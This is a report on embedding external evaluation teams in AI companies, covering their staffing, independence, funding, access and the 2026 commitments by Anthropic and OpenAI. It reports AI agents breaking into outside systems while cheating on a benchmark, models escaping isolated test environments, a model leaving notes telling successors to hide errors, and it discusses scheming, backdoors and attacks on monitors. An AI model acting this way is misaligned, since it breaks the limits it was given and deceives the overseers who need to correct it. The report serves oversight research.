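# External monitoring teams for deployed AI systems: organisation, coverage by risk, and handover to the operator

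## What external monitoring teams do and why they entered AI companies

An external monitoring team watches a running AI system, tests it and helps improve its safeguards. Its members do not work for the company that built the system or the organisation that runs it. Until 2026, outsiders mostly examined a new AI model for a few days before its release and reported what they found. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, began letting them work inside the company for months at a time, with access to internal systems and staff.

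### The parties and what each can see

The *developer* trains the AI model. The *operator* runs the system day to day, and may be a customer, such as a hospital or a bank, or the developer itself. The *external team* comes from outside both. The regulator has legal powers over the developer, the operator or both. The public uses the system or is affected by it.

In a hypothetical case, a bank runs an AI agent, a model that takes a series of actions with software tools instead of only writing text. The agent reads complaints about card payments, looks up the accounts and issues refunds. One night it refunds forty customers twice and marks every case as closed.

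The bank has its ledger, the agent's permissions and a log of the agent's actions, so it eventually finds the double refunds. It will struggle to find the cause, because it knows almost nothing about how the model was developed. The developer has that knowledge, and the cause may be, for example, that the model scored well in training whenever it closed a case quickly. But the developer can't see the ledger, and in its own records (if the contract lets it keep any) each refund looks like an ordinary, valid request. Customers see a balance that is wrong in their favour, and some don't report it. The regulator probably learns of the problem from a report the bank files afterwards. An external team with access to both companies could combine the bank's records with the developer's knowledge of the model.

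When the developer is also the operator and the agent works on the developer's own code, that company alone holds nearly all of the evidence. Most of the events of 2026 were of this kind.

### Monitoring, evaluation and audit

People in the field use these words loosely, and the differences matter for what a team can claim at the end of its work.

*Monitoring* is continuing observation of a system in use. At the bank, a person or a program goes through the agent's real refunds every day and looks for odd ones. An *evaluation* is a test of what a system can do or tends to do. At the bank, the team builds a copy of the bank's software, gives the agent five hundred made-up complaints, some of them fraudulent, and counts the wrong refunds. An *audit* checks an organisation's claims or practices against stated criteria. If the bank claims that a clerk approves every refund above 1,000 dollars,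 the auditor checks the records for the clerk's approval. An audit therefore often examines the company directly and the model only indirectly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for example, covers the safety and security practices of leading AI companies.

One job can involve both evaluation and monitoring. In March 2026 the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) announced that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. This work was an evaluation of Anthropic's monitoring. An evaluator is also not necessarily an outsider. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), counts developers and government agencies as evaluators, along with third parties and independent researchers.

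External teams differ in how often they examine a company and whether they work inside it. In a periodic review, an outsider reads a document the company has finished and publishes an opinion on it. METR's record of its own work (2026) lists several such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, the earliest from October 2025. An *embedded evaluator* is a member of an external team who works inside the company with access to its internal systems. A reviewer mostly works through questions that arise from the company's document, whereas an embedded evaluator can notice something strange in a log and ask the engineer about it the next day. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes a similar benefit: the outsider can follow a model's development and look into the decisions behind its behaviour, while a pre-release tester could only report how the model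 performed.

### Why a test before release cannot replace observation in use

One problem with tests before release is that they are rushed, which companies could fix if they chose to. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the case of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model Astra before release, but it got only four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

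More days of testing would not help with the rest, because the system people use keeps changing after the testers finish. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says new tests are called for when a developer connects a released model to web search or other software, tunes it for a specialised field, or increases the amount of text it can take in at once. Outsiders may also publish a better framework for running agents or a new way around the safeguards, and the same model can then do more for its users than it could when it was tested.

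Sometimes outside testers cannot verify a company's safeguards even before release. In April 2026 AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert effort, found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the model's refusals in general. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

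The setup alone can greatly change how AI agents behave. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than one hundred when they ran in the production ChatGPT setup, according to Tom's Guide. This is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but it also means that a test in one setup can misjudge the risk in another by a factor of one hundred, and may underestimate it.

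Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models have become so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them in contexts where the models believe nobody is watching. Monitoring models in use partly avoids this problem because the tasks are real, but a model may still recognise that it is being monitored.

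Some failures are rare. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance (0.9999^1,000) of missing the behaviour, even if the test copies real use perfectly. An operator that runs 50,000 tasks a day should expect about five cases daily, and whether anyone notices them depends on the monitoring.

Tests are still useful. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Testers can also deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, such as help with a weapon, rather than wait for it to occur in a running system. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that examining only the finished model will not suffice to detect *scheming*, in which a model covertly works against its developer. It wants third parties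 to study the training process as well, and has a stake in the argument because it intends to carry out such studies. Like the other arguments, this one implies that outsiders need access inside the company, since they cannot otherwise see the training.

### Why internal use counts as deployment

Developers use new models for their own coding and research before releasing them to customers. An agent used this way may have access to source code, passwords and a great deal of computing power, so a harmful mistake or attack can happen before the model's release. METR made this point in a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) then assessed the risks from agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

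AI companies also hold unreleased models more powerful than those the public can use, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford pointed out in a remark quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A check that the developer ties to public release therefore comes late for the systems that most need it. In this report, "deployed" therefore includes models that a developer uses internally, even if it never releases them.

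The incidents of summer 2026 stretch even this wide definition, because models that were being tested, not deployed in the ordinary sense, intruded into the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have been isolated, and had entered the real systems of other organisations.

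### From short tests to work inside the company

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. The tests came with conditions. As late as June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed in its post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

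METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, then investigated the July break-in on site. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities for two reasons, the break-in and his view that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. His plan has three steps, and the first is for every leading AI company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded third-party evaluators. The team would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the *alignment* of models and of the training that produces them, meaning roughly whether the models act as their developers intend. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for others.

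Amodei wanted the evaluators to support agreements on the pace of AI progress as well as product safety. His other two steps ask companies, and then governments, to agree to limit that pace, and such agreements are of little use if nobody can check them. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. He cited the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison makes the AI evaluators look somewhat more independent than they are, because bank examiners work for a regulator, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Experts raised this concern in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

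Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the same day. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and added "we will do the same", as quoted in Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026).

The next promise was broader and weaker. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which describes four layers of control:

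- The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that the company fixes what they turn up.
- The company works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

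The signers added that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. For now they are voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't create a common auditor or require a single method of testing. The clause on outsiders also doesn't specify how much access they get or how long they stay. A company could plausibly satisfy it with a yearly visit, though that arrangement would not be employee-like.

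Anthropic was the first to act, naming the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator in mid-September. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had office space, company computers and access to internal systems. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR was then the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI wrote that the assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", in a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and linked the programme to its commitments under the Accord. It conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother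 Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The post did not mention Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, saw as a retreat from that pledge to the weaker promise in the Accord. His criticism seems right, and so does his view that the agreements are still welcome because the partners are credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

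The two companies also differ on how long outsiders should stay. In his announcement on X, reprinted in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), Amodei promised "permanent" access, while Apollo's team has four months at OpenAI. A hospital or bank that wanted such a team for its own system could not simply copy either term. It would have to answer four questions. The first is who should monitor the system. The second is how much of the system's activity, components and risks the team should examine, how deeply and how often (its *coverage*), and whether it should work remotely, on visits or on site (its *presence*). The third is how the operator's own staff will learn the work, so that the team can pass it to them in stages (*handover*). The fourth is what evidence would justify letting the team leave the site, and which outside checks should remain afterwards (the *residual coverage*).

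## Who is on the team, and who appoints and pays it

### The jobs on a team

Suppose the bank whose agent refunded forty customers twice calls in an external team. The log analyst searches the agent's records and finds that every double refund followed a timeout in the payment software. The model evaluator builds a copy of that software, adds timeouts and counts how often the agent pays again. The security specialist tries to trigger a second refund, as a fraudster would. The domain expert, here a specialist in card payments, notices that three of the forty double refunds were correct because the shop had charged those customers twice. The incident investigator interviews the staff who were on duty and works out the order of events that night. The lead agrees with the bank on what the team will examine, settles disputes within the team and is responsible for the report.

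In a small team, one person has to do several of these jobs. Apollo Research divides its staff into science, infrastructure and security, governance, operations, and monitoring and product, so a team from an organisation like that would probably have to bring in its banker or physician from outside.

Reading logs is the task most likely to need more people than the team has. The three people from METR and Redwood Research who investigated the July break-in had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Adding more agents would not fix this, because people would still have to check a sample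 of the agents' summaries against the logs to work out how often they mislead, and that is slow.

### One team, a lead auditor or several teams

The simplest arrangement is a single team that works on site. If the evaluator sees a model hide its errors in a test, she can ask the log analyst that afternoon whether it does the same in real use. METR's six staff at Anthropic form such a team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents they can now see, and he points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot, and wants Anthropic to add embedded staff as its models become more capable. Members of a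 single team also share the same habits, so they will keep missing any problem that none of them thinks to look for.

Alternatively, the operator can sign one contract with a lead auditor, who hires specialists as subcontractors and is responsible for all the work. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to this, although Faculty, the AI business that leads the work, is part of Accenture rather than an outside subcontractor. A hospital would probably find this form the most practical. The lead could hire a radiologist for the two weeks when the team examines a scan-reading model, and the hospital would deal with one organisation throughout. But the radiologist's warnings would reach the hospital through the lead, who might soften them to keep the client. The contract should therefore let each specialist put their findings in the report in full, including those the lead disagrees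 with.

OpenAI chose several teams, each covering a different subject. Each organisation does what it is best at, and a company will find it harder to charm or pressure four organisations than one. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities.

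Giving each team a separate subject can leave some risks uncovered. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained of the assessors' "very narrow scopes" in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI focused the first phase on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so none of the four teams is assigned to study misuse by the public, such as help with a biological weapon. Someone must also combine the four teams' findings, and the company will do it if no outsider has that job.

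A frontier developer probably needs one general team that can follow a problem across subjects, plus specialist teams for the subjects where it is weak. Anthropic seems to be moving in this direction. A bank with one refund agent would do better with a lead auditor than with four contracts.

### The teams at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names three evaluators and mentions early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in. METR will publish its risk assessments. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Faculty will red-team the models (deliberately try to make them misbehave), assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's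 partnership with Accenture isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* assigns each assessor a subject, and Apollo Research's is subversion. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) aims to learn whether models try to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. There is reason to worry about this, because OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during its training that advised future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will test four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's post: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt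 would be detectable.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model earns rewards for good results. It may set its own priorities within that run and will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. A second METR assessment would test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. It said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it wants to know how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (collecting the reward without doing the task properly). Goodfire will work on models while they are still in training.

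By late November 2026, only METR's team at Anthropic had clearly moved in:

| Team | Company | Size or length | Has it started? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff | Yes, by 15 October, according to Anthropic |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of one report | Yes, as a document review, according to CNA |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Five-year investment plan | At an early stage in mid-October, according to CNA |
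| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Apollo gave no start date, according to UA.News |
| METR | OpenAI | One training run, then the monitors | Still a plan in mid-November, according to Mowshowitz |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Due in early December, according to Transluce |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Runs alongside training | Still a plan in mid-November, according to Mowshowitz |

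On 5 November METR published a report on how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that this work is separate from the embedded programme and began well before it. His post is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Who chooses the evaluators

Anthropic has published sensible criteria for its evaluators, but it also decides who meets them. Evaluators must understand how evaluations of advanced models can go wrong, and they must be independent, which Anthropic defines as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it for money or operations.

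OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for problems of security, confidentiality and conflict of interest, under terms that Transluce published. Mother Jones cites such approvals as one reason to doubt that the assessments are independent. Some screening is hard to avoid, because these staff will read the raw reasoning of unreleased models, and what they learn would be valuable to a rival. But a company could use security as a pretext for rejecting an investigator who had embarrassed it. A contract could guard against this by requiring a written reason for every refusal and letting the evaluator publish the number of refusals. Transluce already has the right to report which requests for access OpenAI declined, so extending that right to cover rejected staff would be a small step.

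### When the people who help also judge

External teams are useful partly because they help to fix what they find, and this creates a conflict of interest even when nobody pays them. Suppose the team at the bank writes a filter that blocks a second refund to the same customer on the same day. Six months later, the bank asks the same team to evaluate its refund controls. If the filter has a hole, the team must report its own mistake to its client. Even an honest team may miss the hole, because people who didn't think of one refund at 23:59 and another at 00:01 when they wrote the filter probably won't think of it when they write the test.

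Goodfire, the clearest case among the new teams, mainly monitors and debugs training runs and improves alignment. Its work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make their models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than 5 billion dollars and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though it may well hope for another offer. Goodfire's work could do more for safety than a critical report would, but it is engineering help, and OpenAI should not count it as an independent assessment. If Goodfire's tools change how OpenAI trains a model, someone other than Goodfire should judge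 the result.

The other teams have milder versions of the problem. Apollo Research has already worked with OpenAI on stress tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming, and will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion. Researchers who have published on a method with its developer may be slow to see what they missed, even if they only tested the method and didn't build it. Apollo is also building a tool for monitoring AI agents. If OpenAI bought it, Apollo would be judging its own customer's safeguards. METR recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and has a preliminary agreement to do so again. Testing the same monitors twice is a problem only if METR designed the repairs in between.

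Evaluators who find a flaw should recommend a fix, since withholding it helps nobody, but somebody else should test that fix, preferably someone from a different organisation. A second team from the same organisation would still bring a new perspective, but it would share a director and a reputation with the first, and would find it awkward to announce that the first had failed.

Anthropic and METR use an information barrier within METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This protects Anthropic's secrets and may stop colleagues from pressuring the embedded team to protect another project. It does little to prevent self-review, however, because METR's name is on all of the work. The barrier also stops the embedded team from telling a METR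 colleague who is reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports that a claim in it is wrong.

Rotation, in which new people replace the embedded staff after a fixed period, counters the friendships and shared assumptions that develop when evaluators work alongside a developer's employees. It is difficult in AI because a newcomer needs weeks or months to understand a developer's systems, and few people are qualified. Secrecy makes rotation harder still. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from the METR team for fear of leaks, because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Each rotation from one developer to another would increase that fear, and might lead developers to show evaluators less.

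A cooling-off period would make a former OpenAI engineer wait before assessing OpenAI, and an assessor wait before joining it. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for its programme. The wait before joining seems more valuable, because an assessor who hopes to be hired by a company soon has a reason to be lenient with it. A long wait before assessing would exclude many of the people who know the work best. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had previously worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard. A sensible compromise is to require former employees to disclose their old job and permanently bar them from assessing systems they built.

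### Who pays

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its embedded work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Tom's Guide points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group before the deal, under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture also makes money by helping companies and governments adopt AI.

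On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Under the letter's minimum conditions, which AFP quotes, an evaluator should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

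Accenture appears to fail the letter's condition on commercial business, unless a joint business group is considered insignificant. It might still pass Anthropic's test of financial independence, because a consulting company of its size could survive losing one business partner. The letter's test is better here because a senior consultant may hesitate to publish a finding that would hurt a product the firm helps clients adopt, even if the firm is in no danger of bankruptcy.

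The letter allows ordinary fees, provided they don't depend on the findings. But even with a fixed fee, the evaluator's future income can depend on the findings, because the client decides whether to hire it again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who has just published an unfavourable report might ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Longer contracts would help. If a bank commits to three years at a fixed price and cannot cancel because of a finding, the evaluator can publish two bad reports before worrying about renewal. The bank's board should also sign the contract, since the department that runs the agent has the most to lose from a bad report.

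METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and tokens (the units in which developers meter use of a model). Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. Unpaid evaluators are less dependent on a company than paid ones, but the company can still punish them by ending their access.

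METR is funded by donors. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about 71 million dollars in six months, compared with 13.6 million dollars in contributions in all of 2024, CNBC reported. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That addresses direct payment, but not the broader worry that evaluators, donors and developers belong to the same small circle.

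Philanthropic funding can also be unsteady. In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for long-term commitments of a million dollars or more a year, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising. Donors who worry about catastrophic risks are unlikely to fund monitoring of a bank's refund agent.

METR is now shorter of people than of money. Barnes said the organisation struggled to hire enough researchers despite its funds, when it had about 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to 503,000 dollars, according to Business Standard. A rough calculation supports her. Assuming a researcher costs 600,000 dollars a year in all, 71 million dollars pays for about 118 years of work. Placing six people at each of five developers would take 30 researchers, whom METR could afford for almost four years, but they would be most of its staff. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator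 that tests models on industry-specific tasks, has found hiring easier, growing from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. It may also be closer to what a hospital or bank needs.

A pooled levy would break the financial link between a developer and its evaluator. Every developer would pay into a common fund under a fixed formula, and the fund would pay the evaluators. For example, a levy of 0.1 percent on five developers that each spend 50 billion dollars a year would raise 250 million dollars, more than three times METR's commitments. Developers couldn't withdraw their money after a bad report. They could still control the evaluators if they controlled the fund's board, so the board needs few or no industry members. The levy also needs to be required by law, because each developer would be tempted to let the others pay into a voluntary fund.

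The state can also pay evaluators out of taxes, as Britain does with AISI. The evaluator then doesn't depend on the developer for money, and it can be given legal powers. But few governments can match a salary of 503,000 dollars, and a state-funded evaluator depends on politicians who may want the industry to grow quickly. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and an evaluator funded by his administration would be in a weak position. Of the four sources, a compulsory levy under independent management looks best for frontier developers. A hospital or bank will probably have to pay its own evaluator for now and rely on the contract for protection.

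### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on these questions comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Gujarat required such plants to have regular environmental audits, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

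About half of the plants, chosen at random, stayed under this system, and the rest moved to a reformed one. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so that a plant could no longer choose a lenient one, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technical staff also returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors in the reformed system earned more if their readings were accurate.

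Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 percent actually did. The reform made auditors about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Plants' emissions then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations (roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants), and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

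The result undermines the hope that professional pride will keep auditors honest when the client chooses and pays them. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most. An AI company that adopted central payment alone could not count on the same effect.

Back-checks should work fairly well for AI. Suppose an external team reads thousands of an agent's transcripts and passes them as harmless. A second team then rereads a random 300 and finds 18 harmful ones. The first team's report needs correcting, and a team that expects such a check will read more carefully. Reports about a model's intentions are harder to back-check, because two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model was scheming or confused, whereas a second measurement of a chimney's emissions gives a number to compare with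 the first.

Random assignment suits hospitals and banks better than frontier developers. There are thousands of hospitals, and there could eventually be hundreds of evaluators. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier developer from inside, and they have different skills, so a lottery might send an expert in the inner workings of models to investigate a biological risk. An outside body could still choose among the qualified teams, which would at least take the choice away from the company.

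Gujarat's regulator could also punish or close a plant when a report showed that it was polluting, which probably explains some of the fall in emissions. The White House Accord gives nobody a comparable power over AI developers.

### What accreditation would change

In June 2025 Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed that governments license *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that would test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to rely on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in their favour.

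California has gone furthest in this direction. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for these organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Anthropic backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them the day he signed them. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards such a system.

At the federal level, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Licensed verification organisations are a key part of the bill, and Fathom helped to draft the language. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said he had met one of the sponsors to support that part of the bill. The bill had not become law by October, so there was no national licence for AI evaluators.

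A hospital can use a registry to find out which auditors exist. Under a licensing system, the state can also reject incompetent evaluators and revoke the licences of dishonest ones, so an evaluator has more to lose than its client. But Gujarat's auditors already needed the regulator's certification when they reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the pollution limit, when the actual figure was 59 percent. If developers can still choose and pay their own licensed verifiers, licensing will need to be supported by back-checks and a regulator willing to withdraw licences.

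## What the team is allowed to see

Even an evaluator with no financial ties to a company will miss a problem if the company withholds the evidence. The bank's external team could link the double refunds to timeouts only because the bank let it search the agent's records. A team may also need access to the model and to the staff who build and run it, and enough time and computing power to use this access.

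### The model

The simplest kind of access lets a team send the model prompts and read its answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues call this *black-box* access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). It can also cover *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved during training), a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and the raw *chain of thought* (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). Evaluators who can't read this reasoning will struggle to tell a model that cannot do a task from one that deliberately doesn't. If they find that the finished model hides its errors, they need checkpoints to work out when in training this began, so that engineers know which change to undo.

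*Grey-box* access covers some of the model's internals. The team can train the model further on the team's own data, which may bring out abilities that prompts don't, or read the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose the bank's agent pays a second time after one in 10,000 timeouts, and this choice depends on a single word. With prompts alone, the team must run the situation about 30,000 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one second payment. With the probabilities, it can read the figure of 0.0001 from one run. Real agents' choices usually depend on many words, so in practice the probabilities reduce the number of runs by less.

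*White-box* access lets a team see everything, including the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it works. Without it, a team will probably miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. If the refund agent approves any complaint containing a certain twelve-character string, a tester who doesn't know the string will almost never type it. Charnock and colleagues think such flaws are very hard to find with prompts, even for evaluators who have the full training data. Their evidence comes from models that anyone can download, because as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. Goodfire's analysis of model internals at OpenAI should show how much white-box access helps with closed models.

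### Information

Without the training data, a team can't tell whether a good test result reflects the model's general behaviour or training for that test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave the example of a test of whether a model resists being shut down. He said only access to the training data can show whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

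A team also needs the company's own test results, and preferably the transcripts, because a company can run a test ten times and report the best run. Charnock and colleagues note that in one earlier evaluation, OpenAI only attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's. Such a statement is better than nothing, but METR couldn't use it to find a mistake that both organisations had made.

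Logs and incident records contain failures that never became public. If a clerk at the bank had noticed the double refunds the same night and reversed them by hand, the ledger would look correct the next morning, and only the incident record would show the error. Internal messages can show what people knew beforehand. For example, an engineer may have warned a month earlier that the agent repeats payments after timeouts, and a manager may have launched it anyway. The bank's official risk report would probably include the decision to launch but leave out the warning.

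Reviewers who don't work inside the company can still see some internal evidence. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied on internal test suites, monitoring for signs that research was accelerating, and a survey of how staff used its models, but gave readers only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of the evidence through other work with Anthropic, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

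### People

A team can request a document only if it suspects that the document exists, but employees can point out documents it doesn't know about. "They tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR. Interviews help less if the company picks everyone the team meets, because it may leave out someone who knows about a problem. Employees therefore also need a way to contact the team themselves.

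Staff must also feel safe to talk. In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the July break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In a letter described in Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

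OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI gave no details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, an engineer who isn't sure what they may share will now probably tell evaluators less. A company that brings in outside evaluators should give its staff a written list of what they may discuss with them.

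### Time and computing resources

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Companies have often given testers much less time. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but by the spring of 2025 OpenAI sometimes allowed less than a week for a new model, according to a Financial Times report relayed in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Apollo Research and AISI also had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators can find obvious vulnerabilities in one to three weeks, but usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

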